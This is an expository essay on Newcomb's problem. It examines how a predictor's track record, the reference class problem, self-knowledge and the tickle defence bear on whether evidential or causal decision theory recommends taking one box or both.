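After hearing the claim, the chooser should have a credence of only 1/11 that the record is perfect, even though the prior probability that the witness was honest was 90 per cent. Under a uniform prior, every number of hits from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so the chooser's initial credence in a perfect record was 1/101. The probability that the record was imperfect and the witness dishonest was 100/101 × 0.1, which is ten times as large. Given the claim, the average value of R is 0.54.

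A second witness of the same kind, whose honesty is independent of the first's, raises the credence in a perfect record to 1/2 and the average accuracy to 0.74. A third raises them to 0.91 and 0.95. If the same person could have paid all three, the second and third add little or nothing. The result also depends on how a dishonest witness would behave. A liar who picked a number at random would claim a perfect record only once in 101 times, so the chooser could believe that claim almost as readily as any other. Even with a single witness whom the chooser probably disbelieves, EDT favours one-boxing, because the average accuracy of 0.54 is above the threshold of 0.5005.

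Neal describes how somebody could use false witnesses to build a real predictor. The predictor needs to learn how various kinds of people choose when they believe it is accurate, before it has any accuracy to report. Neal therefore imagines it bribing people to pose as earlier participants and testify that it predicted their choices correctly. With the data gathered this way, the predictor could later make forecasts as good as it had claimed, and cite a genuine record to later participants. An early participant and a late one might hear the same claim from equally convincing people, though the claim would be true only for the late one. Neal accepts that late participants might need some guarantee of authenticity.

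### What a flawless record suggests about the method

A record is also evidence about how the predictor works. Suppose the chooser is considering two explanations for 100 hits in 100. On one, the predictor is a good judge of character who is right 90 per cent of the time. On the other, it has a method that cannot fail, which might be perfect foresight or might be a trick, such as a hidden assistant who fills or empties the closed box after seeing the choice. An infallible method would certainly produce 100 hits, and the judge of character would do so with probability 0.9^100. The record therefore favours the infallible method by about 37,600 to 1. Its force is much smaller if the honest predictor is better:

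| Accuracy of the fallible method | Odds by which 100 hits in 100 favour an infallible one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37,600 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 169 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 to 1 |

The chooser has to multiply these odds by the prior odds. If they initially thought an honest judge of character was a million times as likely as a trick, they should now think it only about 27 times as likely, which puts their credence in a trick at 3.6 per cent.

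Let c be the chooser's credence that their choice affects what they will find in the closed box, so that it will be full if they take it alone and empty if they take both. One-boxing gains them $999,000 if their choice has this effect and costs them $1,000 if it does not. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better in expectation when c × 999,000 is more than (1 − c) × 1,000, which simplifies to c > 0.001. With a c of 3.6 per cent, a follower of CDT should take one box.

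Phyllis McKay argued in a 2004 paper, *Newcomb's Problem: The Causalists Get Rich*, that the predictor's success can give even a causal reasoner reason to one-box. Neal reports that she considers a perfectly accurate predictor and asks whether a chooser might conclude that the choice influences a forecast that appears to have been made already. She decides that backward causation raises too many new problems and considers the possibility of cheating instead.

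The strength of this argument depends on the honest alternatives to a trick. Suppose the chooser began with a credence of one in a million in a trick, one in a hundred in an honest method that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the rest in the judge of character. The honest method explains the record nearly as well as the trick does, and it was ten thousand times as likely to begin with. After the 100 hits, the chooser's credence in a trick is only about one in 9,000, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. McKay's conclusion therefore applies to a chooser who finds honest near-perfect prediction hardly more believable than fraud.

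The usual reply is that such an argument changes the problem. James Joyce, a defender of CDT whom Price (2011) quotes in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, defines a Newcomb problem partly by the chooser's belief that their act will not affect the prediction. Neal's own conditions include evidence about the setup so strong that participants ignore the possibility of a mistake. On these definitions, a chooser who suspects there is a hidden assistant faces a different problem, in which EDT and CDT agree. But McKay's advice still applies to anyone who has that suspicion. To meet the definition, a chooser must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the choice has no influence, even after seeing a record that makes influence more probable.

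### Success against known chances

Price, a philosopher, asks what one should believe when a reliable report of success conflicts with known chances. In his first example, God offers a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan, who is also truthful, adds that whenever the bettor bets in future, the coin will land tails about 99 per cent of the time. If the bettor goes by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. If they go by Satan's report, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

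Lewis held that credences should normally match known chances, but he made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a glimpse of the result in a crystal ball. Under that exception, betting on tails seems right. Price argues that the exception is hard to reconcile with Lewis's version of CDT, which uses credences that are not conditional on the act. Suppose the bettor may also decline to bet. Satan's information now concerns only what happens if they bet, so CDT ignores it and recommends heads. Merely being free to turn down a gift would then reverse which of the two bets CDT recommends. Lewis noticed that supposed foreknowledge of chance events was troublesome for decision theory and said he had no firm views about such cases.

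Price then turns the example into a version of Newcomb's problem. A fair coin tossed at midnight decides whether the closed box will contain a million dollars, and the chooser must decide beforehand whether to take the extra $1,000. The crystal ball shows that the box will contain the million for 99 per cent of future one-boxers but only 1 per cent of future two-boxers. The payoffs and conditional probabilities match those of the standard problem with an R of 0.99, even though the coin is fair and no one has made a forecast.

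The philosopher Ned Hall would say that the chances are strange in such cases, since chance is by definition what would guide a reasonable person who had all the evidence. Price makes the same proposal about causation. On his account, if an act remains good evidence for an outcome for the person deliberating, the outcome causally depends on the act, even if the outcome is in the past. CDT would then recommend one-boxing in the standard problem. Price allows others to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but thinks they should then admit that rational choice follows the evidence in these cases. He recognises that a two-boxer can resist here. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, but someone who one-boxes and finds the million would, on the usual view, have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

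In Price's examples, the conflict comes from testimony about future tosses. An actual record would also be evidence against the description of the coin. A fair coin that was independent of people's choices would have about a one in 10^30 chance of matching 100 choices in a row. Unless they were absolutely certain that the coin was fair and independent, anyone who saw such a record would come to suspect that it was biased or that something linked it to the choices.

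Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, discuss a case with a track record, which the philosopher Michael Dummett described in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for several months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational for him to say the word, though the contents of each envelope are already fixed. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying it, which makes the case a Newcomb problem. They argue that a causal theorist who stipulates normal causation must still explain why causation in that sense should guide a person who can see that people who ignore it do better.

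If Dummett's man says "Click!" over every envelope, however, his record covers only one of the two acts, like a record made up entirely of two-boxers. The envelopes might have held no bills anyway, because his creditors may have stopped writing to him. He could find out by tossing a coin before opening each envelope and saying the word only when it landed heads. Price uses a similar test to separate two kinds of correlation. He imagines assigning people at random to take one box or both, and asks whether the one-boxers would still be richer. They would be if the predictor were a true seer, but he thinks any remotely realistic predictor would fail badly with random choices. If he is right, a long record of people who chose for their own reasons is weak evidence of what would happen to people who chose by tossing a coin.

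### What the chooser's own result adds

After opening the closed box, the chooser can add one more case to the record. Suppose the predictor had 90 hits and 10 misses before, so the average value of R was 91/102, or 0.892. If the forecast about the chooser was right, the average rises to 92/103, or 0.893. If it was wrong, the average falls to 91/103, or 0.883. A miss moves the average about eight times as far as a hit because the chooser expected a hit.

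Before the box is open, the chooser can't add their own result to the track record. The possible rise and fall in the estimate, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out exactly, so expecting to learn the result is no reason to change the estimate. Once known, the result changes the estimate more if few people have made the same choice. After five correctly forecast one-boxers, a sixth correct forecast would raise the average for R1 from 0.857 to 0.875, while a miss would lower it to 0.75.

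### How people respond to a claimed record

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65 per cent of participants one-boxed. Their only evidence of the predictor's record was what the experimenters told them, and that record was invented. The question came at the end of a session made up mostly of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. According to Neal, the experimenters said that a program from MIT had been analysing the participants' answers throughout. Participants had to tell the person in charge their preference before pressing a key to see the points, supposedly so that the program could not change its guess.

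Under EDT, the announced figures made one-boxing worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. The announcement gave no counts, so the 92 per cent of one-boxers who had supposedly found the points could have been 11 people out of 12, and the 17 per cent of two-boxers one person out of six. With uniform priors, records that small would give averages of 0.857 for R1 and 0.75 for R2, and one-boxing would still be worth 214 points against 82.5 for two-boxing. Doubts about sample size therefore gave a follower of EDT no reason to switch to two-boxing, though doubts about the experimenters' honesty might have.

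In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky interpret the choices as a failure to reason through the consequences and suggest a form of "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome that is already settled, without believing that they can. Neal points out that the stakes were small and the whole session took about 40 minutes, so participants had little reason to question the claim or think for long. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures probably overstate what a real program could do, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

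*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two later experiments, which were also meant to make it clearer that the choice could not affect the prediction. Participants recruited online imagined being on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will take it, and $1 million has gone into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. Refusing therefore corresponds to one-boxing. In the second experiment, participants read that the machine had made 2 million predictions without an error. According to the paper, the first experiment's story was identical except that it lacked a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before the show.

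| Study | People counted | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% |

One-boxing fell from 85 to 34 per cent between the two game-show experiments, although the machine's record was the same. Besides the added sentence, the second experiment used a different recruitment site and four comprehension questions instead of two. The two extra questions were about cases in which the machine is wrong, and the paper suggests that they made the larger difference by drawing attention to the fact that one's choice doesn't affect whether the money is there. Each experiment excluded about 71 per cent of its recruits for failing the attention or comprehension checks, and the money in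 both was imaginary.

On a uniform prior, 2 million successes leave a probability of only about one in 2 million that the next forecast will be wrong. Neither experiment asked participants how likely they thought the machine was to be right about them, so the two-boxers may have accepted the record but thought it irrelevant to the choice, or they may not have applied it to themselves. Participants also imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. For anyone who trusted the machine, learning that they had refused the $1,000 would have meant they were almost certainly a million dollars richer. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had taken it. Some may simply have wanted to stand by their choice, but it seems unlikely that many had the record in mind.

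## Applying other people's record to one's own case

A chooser may accept that the predictor has predicted 90 per cent of other people correctly and still doubt that it is 90 per cent likely to be right in their own case. The chooser's own-case accuracy is the credence they should have that the prediction is right, given an act and everything else they know. It can differ between the two acts, so each act has its own value, and these two values replace R1 and R2 in the earlier calculations. EDT favours one-boxing when their sum is more than 1.001.

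### When the record carries over

The chooser can adopt the predictor's accuracy, R, as their own if the case meets Neal's condition for a genuine Newcomb problem. In symbols, the condition is:

Pr(right | one-box and B) = Pr(right | two-box and B) = R

B stands for everything the chooser knows, including how the predictor works and how far they have got in their own thinking. The condition can hold even if they know a great deal about themselves. For example, knowing that they have a headache doesn't violate it if the predictor is as accurate for one-boxers with headaches as for other one-boxers, and likewise for two-boxers.

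The idea is older than this formula. As Neal notes, Ellery Eells in 1981 distinguished "Type-A" beliefs, which concern a participant picked at random, from "Type-B" beliefs, which concern the particular person who is deciding. Only Type-B beliefs matter for the decision, but a record drawn from other people directly supports only Type-A beliefs. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, closes this gap by stipulation in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He writes that anyone who faces Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from all the others who face it. People differ in thousands of ways, so much depends on which differences count as relevant.

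The condition is stricter than EDT requires. If the predictor's record shows an accuracy of 0.9, but its accuracy in the chooser's own case is 0.7 for both acts, the 0.9 figure does not apply to the chooser, yet EDT still favours one-boxing by a wide margin. A chooser who wrongly uses 0.9 can therefore still make the choice EDT recommends.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group whose frequencies somebody uses to set a probability for one member. Every chooser belongs to many groups, and the predictor may have done well with some and badly with others. Suppose that 1,000 people have one-boxed, including 40 philosophy students, two of whom used to work in military intelligence. With the uniform prior used earlier, the estimates might look like this:

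| One-boxers in the record | Number | Predicted correctly | Average value of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 0.899 |
| Philosophy students | 40 | 26 | 0.643 |
| Philosophy students from military intelligence | 2 | 0 | 0.250 |

A philosophy student who used to work in military intelligence belongs to all three groups. The traditional advice, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Two people are too few for reliable statistics, and 40 may be too few as well.

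Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 article, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that this difficulty arises for any account of probability informative enough to guide belief and action, though philosophers often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. He thinks part of it goes away if one accepts that probabilities are always conditional. The probability that the predictor is right about this student then always depends on which class she is placed in. But she still has to decide which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

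A Bayesian can combine the classes but has to decide how much weight to give each. If the student treats the average for philosophy students as worth ten earlier cases and then adds the two misses, she gets 0.54. If she treats it as worth 100 cases, she gets 0.63. Her estimate of how closely former intelligence officers resemble other philosophy students has to come mostly from her prior, because two cases provide little evidence about it.

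In principle, EDT picks out a reference class, because it requires the chooser to use everything they know. But nobody else shares all of that knowledge, so there are no frequencies for the class. The chooser can avoid this problem if Neal's condition holds, because then nothing that sets them apart from other one-boxers or two-boxers changes the answer.

### The philosophy student and the oracle

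*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) introduces Newcomb's problem with a game show scene. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants before they come on stage. One, a single working parent of three, takes only the closed box and wins a million dollars. The other is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates scoff at the parent's choice. She tells the host that Cassandra asked only about her studies, then takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty.

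Neal argues that the student is not facing Newcomb's problem. She knows that Cassandra had only one fact to go on, and she can infer from her classmates' scorn what most philosophy students do. She can therefore work out, before she chooses, that the closed box is empty. Cassandra is right about 99 per cent of contestants, but her accuracy in the student's own case is close to 1 if the student takes both boxes and close to 0 if she takes one.

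He then tries to repair the story. Suppose the student has just begun her course after a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what other philosophy students think of the problem. She may then regard her own choice as a sign of what they usually choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But she may also think that her career makes her unrepresentative of philosophy students. Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of them and have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

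Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing. They agree that a record alone is not enough, and would take both boxes if the predictor's successes were lucky guesses. But they assume that some causal process leads to each player's decision and that the predictor can foresee the result, even if the player cannot identify the signs. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions fit together over time, so the character Cassandra sees in the interview also shapes the later choice. They compare this to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the two halves of the swing are not independent.

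If that is right, a late decision can still be good evidence about an early forecast. But it is an odd argument to apply to this Cassandra, because she asked only one question. Two philosophy students who give the same answer will get the same forecast even if they choose differently. A student who, unlike her classmates, took one box would most likely have got nothing. The golf analogy works only if the predictor finds out much more about each player.

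### Knowing one's kind and the predictor's rule

In the game show, the student knows both her own kind and what the predictor forecasts for it. Neal works out what happens when a chooser lacks some of this knowledge. One of his examples has three kinds of people, here called X, Y and Z, and a predictor that leaves some forecasts to chance so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In a population of 1,000 it looks like this:

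| Kind | People | Take one box | Take both boxes | Chance of a one-box forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 160 | 40 | 1 |
| Y | 300 | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| Z | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.633 |

R1 and R2 are both 0.707. Suppose a chooser knows all these figures but not which kind they belong to, so they start with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for X, Y and Z. If they suppose that they one-box, these become 0.30, 0.06 and 0.65, because 160 of the 540 one-boxers are in X, 30 in Y and 350 in Z. The closed box is certainly full for someone in X, certainly empty for someone in Y, and full with probability 0.633 for someone in Z. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the new credences, gives a probability of 0.707 that the box is full. The same steps for two-boxing give a probability of 0.707 that it is empty.

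The weighted average is the same sum that defines R1 and R2, so a chooser who doesn't know their own kind always gets exactly R. They also don't need to know the sizes of the kinds or the predictor's rule, because the answer is R whatever those are.

Telling the chooser their kind as well as the rule destroys the link:

| What the chooser knows about their kind | Own-case accuracy if they one-box | Own-case accuracy if they two-box | Sum |
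|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| It is X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It is Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is Z | 0.633 | 0.367 | 1 |

If choosers already know which kind of person they are, their choice gives no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes whichever kind they are. People almost always know their own age and height, but Neal points out that few know their brain volume or which gene variants they carry. The predictor can also keep its method secret. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might be using church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant orders. People there would know a good deal about themselves but have little idea which facts mattered to the prediction.

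EDT's recommendation thus depends on whether the chooser has learned which kind they are, and some philosophers find this suspicious. Neal reports an argument by John Pollock, who imagines that the predictor bases the prediction on a gene and that a test can reveal which variant the chooser carries. Someone who knew the result would take both boxes, whatever it was. Pollock concludes that an untested person should do the same, and should refuse to pay $500 for the test. Ahmed replies that the chooser faces different problems before and after the test. The act is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so different acts can be rational. He thinks that assuming the same act must be rational both times amounts to assuming that EDT is false. Neal finds Pollock's reasoning persuasive.

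### One's own choice as a sample of one

A chooser may know what kind of person they are without knowing what people of that kind usually do. Their own choice then gives them some evidence of what those people do. It is a sample of one, but in some circumstances that is enough to preserve R.

In Neal's simplest example, everyone belongs to a single kind. The predictor finds out what share of a town's people would take one box. If most would, it fills everyone's closed box, and if most would not, it leaves everyone's closed box empty. The participants learn that 80 per cent of the town would make the same choice, but not which choice that is.

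Suppose that the chooser thinks the two possibilities equally likely and regards themselves as a typical resident. For a town of 1,000 people, the possibilities are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Most people one-box, and every closed box is full | 800 | 200 |
| Most people two-box, and every closed box is empty | 200 | 800 |

Of the 1,000 one-boxers in this table, 800 are in the row where every closed box is full. If the chooser takes one box, their credence that it is full should therefore be 0.8. If they take both boxes, their credence that the closed box is empty should also be 0.8. In general, when the majority's share is R, Bayes's rule gives

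0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

for each act.

The chooser estimates the predictor's accuracy in their own case as R, here 0.8, for both acts, but the predictor doesn't have this accuracy in any actual town. If most residents one-box, it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, and the reverse is true if most two-box. Its accuracy for one-boxers (R1) and its accuracy for two-boxers (R2) therefore add up to 1 in either town. The chooser's two estimates add up to 1.6 because the chooser doesn't know which town this is and their choice is evidence about it. With these estimates, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

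The calculation started from even credences. A chooser who already has some idea of what most people do will get different results:

| Prior credence that most people one-box | Own-case accuracy if they one-box | Own-case accuracy if they two-box | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.973 | 1.281 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.997 | 1.036 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.9997 | 1.004 |
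| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.99997 | 1.0004 |

The own-case accuracies soon move away from 0.8, but their sum stays above 1.001 until the prior credence falls to about one in 3,750. If these figures applied to the philosophy student, EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if she were more than 99.97 per cent sure that most of her fellow students do. Neal is right that such a student doesn't face a proper Newcomb problem, but unless she is nearly certain of what her classmates do, EDT recommends the same choice as it would in one.

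The chooser also has to see themselves as typical. Someone who believed their choice was unrelated to other people's would learn nothing about the town from it. Neal suggests that the predictor could help by choosing a population that nobody has firm opinions about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week, and by not telling participants exactly which population it sampled.

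### Several kinds and private traits

When there is more than one kind of chooser, the chooser's act is still a sample of one, but it takes more steps to work out what can be inferred from it. Neal calculates the results for a predictor whose accuracy is 0.7. His chooser knows which kind they belong to and how large each kind is, but not how common one-boxing is in any of them. They start with a uniform prior for the share of one-boxers in each kind, then rule out every combination of shares under which no predictor using those kinds could be 0.7 accurate. They then update on their own act, which makes a high share of one-boxers in their kind more probable if they one-box and less probable if they two-box. Because the predictor's rule depends on these shares, the chooser ends up with a credence about what the predictor forecast for them.

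The chooser may also have a private trait that the predictor doesn't use, such as having read Nozick's essay or getting a headache while thinking. In the rows about private traits below, there are two kinds of equal size, and the trait is equally common in both.

| What the chooser knows | Own-case accuracy if they one-box | Own-case accuracy if they two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Their kind is half of all people | 0.700 | 0.700 |
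| Their kind is 80% of people | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Their kind is 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| They lack a private trait that 20% of people have | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| They have a private trait that 20% of people have | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Their kind is 20% of people, with a lopsided prior | 0.769 | 0.287 |

When the kinds are the same size, the chooser's estimate is exactly R. When 80% of the population belongs to one kind and the record is 0.7, members of the larger kind should trust the predictor slightly more than its record suggests (0.717), and members of the smaller kind should trust it less (0.631). The weighted average of these figures is still the record, since 0.8 × 0.717 + 0.2 × 0.631 is about 0.7. The record is closer to the figure for the larger kind because that kind has more weight in the average.

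A rare private trait lowers own-case accuracy further. The predictor goes by what most people in a kind do, and four-fifths of the kind lack the trait, so a chooser who has it belongs to the minority with less influence on the forecast. If only a tiny share of people had the trait, their choices would hardly affect the predictor's rule, and own-case accuracy would approach 0.5.

That last result assumes that people with the trait and people without it choose for unconnected reasons, so how one group chooses is no evidence about how the other does. The fall is much smaller in a version where Neal drops this assumption. In that version, people's kinds and private traits separately influence how they choose, and the chooser is unsure how common anything is. Someone who expects about a third of people to share their trait gets 0.68.

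The figure of 0.287 in the last row is the lowest that Neal reports. It comes from a prior that makes two-boxing more likely in both kinds, with one-boxers expected to make up about 28 per cent of the larger kind and 40 per cent of the smaller. A predictor that correctly forecasts 70 per cent of one-boxers must forecast one-boxing for some people, and members of the smaller kind are more likely to get that forecast. A chooser in that kind should therefore expect a full box whatever they do, with probability 0.769 if they take one box and 0.713 if they take both. The own-case accuracies still add up to 1.056, and under EDT one-boxing is worth $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000. In every case that Neal tabulates, however far the chooser's figures are from R, EDT recommends the same choice as it would if the record carried over exactly.

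Neal also proves four general results, Claims A to D. All of them assume that the chooser knows R and their own kind, and has no other relevant information except what each claim mentions.

- Claim A: if the kinds are all the same size and the chooser's prior treats them alike, own-case accuracy is exactly R for both acts.
- Claim B: if the chooser knows the sizes and their prior treats one-boxing and two-boxing alike, own-case accuracy is the same for both acts, though it may differ from R.
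- Claim C: if the chooser doesn't know the sizes and their prior treats the kinds alike in size as well as in behaviour, own-case accuracy is again exactly R.
- Claim D: the same holds if the chooser also has private traits that the predictor doesn't use, provided that the prior treats those alike too.

Claims A, C and D all rest on the idea that learning "I am in kind X" is no more useful than learning an arbitrary label if nothing in the chooser's prior distinguishes one kind from another. The chooser is then in the same position as someone who doesn't know their kind. In the proofs, treating the kinds alike means that the prior stays the same when one rotates all the labels by the same number of places.

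These assumptions are hard to satisfy, because most people have at least a vague opinion about whether philosophy students or engineers are more likely to take both boxes, and that is enough to break the symmetry. Neal accepts that private knowledge is the biggest threat to his condition, and that no real person could include all of their private knowledge in such a calculation. He thinks a predictor could reduce the threat by concealing its categories or using narrow ones, since a trait that is rare in the population may be common within a narrow category.

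### The thought "I am unusual"

Someone facing the choice may decide that the predictor's record with other people doesn't apply to them because they are unusual. In Neal's examples, a person may have grown up among fringe religious beliefs that seem to have shaped how they think, or may come up with what seems an especially clever argument for taking both boxes and doubt that any predictor could have expected them to think of it.

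It takes a great deal of such doubt to change what EDT recommends. Let c be the chooser's credence that an accuracy of 0.9 applies to them, and suppose that otherwise the predictor does no better with them than a coin toss. Their own-case accuracy is then

0.9 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.4 × c.

EDT favours one-boxing when own-case accuracy is above 0.5005, which means when c is above 0.00125. A chooser would therefore have to be at least 99.875 per cent sure of being an exception to justify taking both boxes under EDT. This figure depends heavily on the relative size of the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, own-case accuracy would have to exceed 0.55 and c would have to exceed 0.125, so a chooser who was 87.5 per cent sure of being an exception could reasonably take both boxes.

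The figure of 0.5 can be used whenever the chooser's act reveals nothing about the forecast. This includes the case of someone who suspects the predictor gives all people like them the same forecast, because the accuracies for the two acts would then be 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A lower figure is needed for someone who thinks the predictor is usually wrong about people like them, which could happen if it relied on a sign that goes with one-boxing in most people but with two-boxing in the chooser's group. If it were wrong about nine in ten of that group, whichever way they chose, EDT would recommend one-boxing only when c was above about 0.5.

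Doubt about whether the record applies to oneself affects the estimate much more than the choice. A chooser who thinks there is a 50% chance that they are an exception, for whom the predictor does no better than a coin toss, should estimate its accuracy in their own case at 0.7 instead of 0.9. If they take both boxes, they should put the odds that the closed box is empty at seven to three instead of nine to one.

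Thinking oneself unusual may also be fairly common. If 30 per cent of earlier choosers thought they were unusual and the predictor was right about 90 per cent of everyone, it must have been right about at least two-thirds of that group. Neal, discussing a variant of the problem, imagines that somebody has interviewed past participants and grouped them by what they had read and how they had reasoned, and that the predictor was right about much the same share of each group. Such a survey would be better evidence than an overall accuracy figure. But it would have to count one-boxers and two-boxers separately, because the predictor can have a high hit rate within a group even if R1 is zero.

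### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, and a chooser who has no reason to think themselves special should expect the same result from the same choice. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, describe this as the best-known argument for EDT. It relies on people being able to know in advance that the acts EDT recommends have the better return. As Neal notes, Ahmed and Price take the predictor to be 95 per cent reliable, which makes the average $950,000 for one-boxers and $51,000 for two-boxers, but the argument should apply equally at 51 per cent.

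Nobody disputes these averages. The dispute is over which people the chooser should compare. Suppose that 1,000 people divide evenly between the two choices and that the predictor is right about 90 per cent of each group:

| People compared | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Those whose closed box was full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those whose closed box was empty | $0 | $1,000 |

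A two-boxer thinks the fair comparison is between people who faced the same boxes. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that two-boxers have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is there. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, similarly gives the standard response that one-boxers do tend to end up richer, but not because they choose better.

Some two-boxers add that those who left with a thousand dollars never had an opportunity to get more. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts a common view of Frankfurt cases has to give up this defence. In these cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never needs to, because the person does it unprompted. Philosophers who use such cases usually say that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Even if the paper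 is right, its argument affects only two-boxers who hold this view.

Other writers have tried to connect riches and rationality in a way that suits CDT. Frank Arntzenius proposed an example in which followers of EDT predictably do worse, though Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe mentions another two-boxer, Chris, who found the closed box full and ended up richer than Erica. Erica answers that what matters is how much a one-boxer would make on average over many games, not how individuals compare. Chloe eventually agrees that rational choice has something to do with long-run riches, but concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create, not the wealth they end up with.

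Someone who plays only once cannot work out Erica's average accuracy over many games from their own results. Repeated play would also change the problem, since even a follower of CDT might have reason to take one box if each choice affected later forecasts. Neal excludes this by requiring that the chooser care only about the money from a single game. A single player therefore has to take the average from other people's results and decide which people to count.

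The disagreement is especially clear when the predictor gives everyone in a town the same forecast. As Neal points out, the taunt fails within any one town, because the closed boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. Suppose the predictor visits many towns of equal size, and 80 per cent of people one-box in half of them while 80 per cent two-box in the other half. Across all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A follower of EDT goes by these averages, since they cannot tell which sort of town they live in and their own choice is evidence about it. A follower of CDT replies that they live in one particular town, that their choice cannot move them to another, and that two-boxers did better in every town.

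## What choosers learn about the prediction by watching themselves deliberate

A chooser who doesn't know which kind of person they are may begin to find out while deciding, by noticing a strong inclination towards one option or seeing where their reasoning is heading. If the predictor relied on whatever causes that inclination, the chooser can learn something about the prediction before they act. Acting may then give them no further evidence about it, and the predictor's record with other people would no longer give its accuracy in their case.

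### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually introduce this idea with a medical example. In his 1969 essay, Nozick imagined a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a preference for an academic career, and a person who may carry it and is deciding whether to go to graduate school. Most discussions now use the smoking lesion instead. Neal quotes Ahmed's version, in which Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She would enjoy it, and she believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. (In reality, of course, smoking causes cancer.)

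Suppose that half of 1,000 people have the lesion:

| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| People without it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

If Susan relies on the bottom row and fears cancer enough, then according to EDT she should abstain, because smoking would be bad news. According to CDT, she should smoke, because abstaining would not protect her. As far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke, so the case looks like a counterexample to EDT.

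The usual reply is the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes (the "tickle"), and that everyone with the lesion feels this desire and nobody else does. When Susan notices the desire, her credence that she will get cancer rises to 60 per cent, before she decides whether to smoke. Smoking would not raise it further, because people with the lesion get cancer equally often whether they smoke or not. The desire screens off the act from the cancer, so EDT now recommends smoking.

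The desire doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the lesion. If one in ten people with the lesion lacked the desire and one in ten people without the lesion had it, Susan's credence in cancer on noticing her desire would be 55 per cent. It would stay at 55 per cent whether she then smoked or abstained, provided the lesion affects smoking only through the desire.

The same reasoning can apply to Newcomb's problem. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a chooser who feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the closed box is full. If they feel it, the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the forecast is certainly right if they take one box and certainly wrong if they take both. Their own-case accuracies are therefore 1 and 0. These add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

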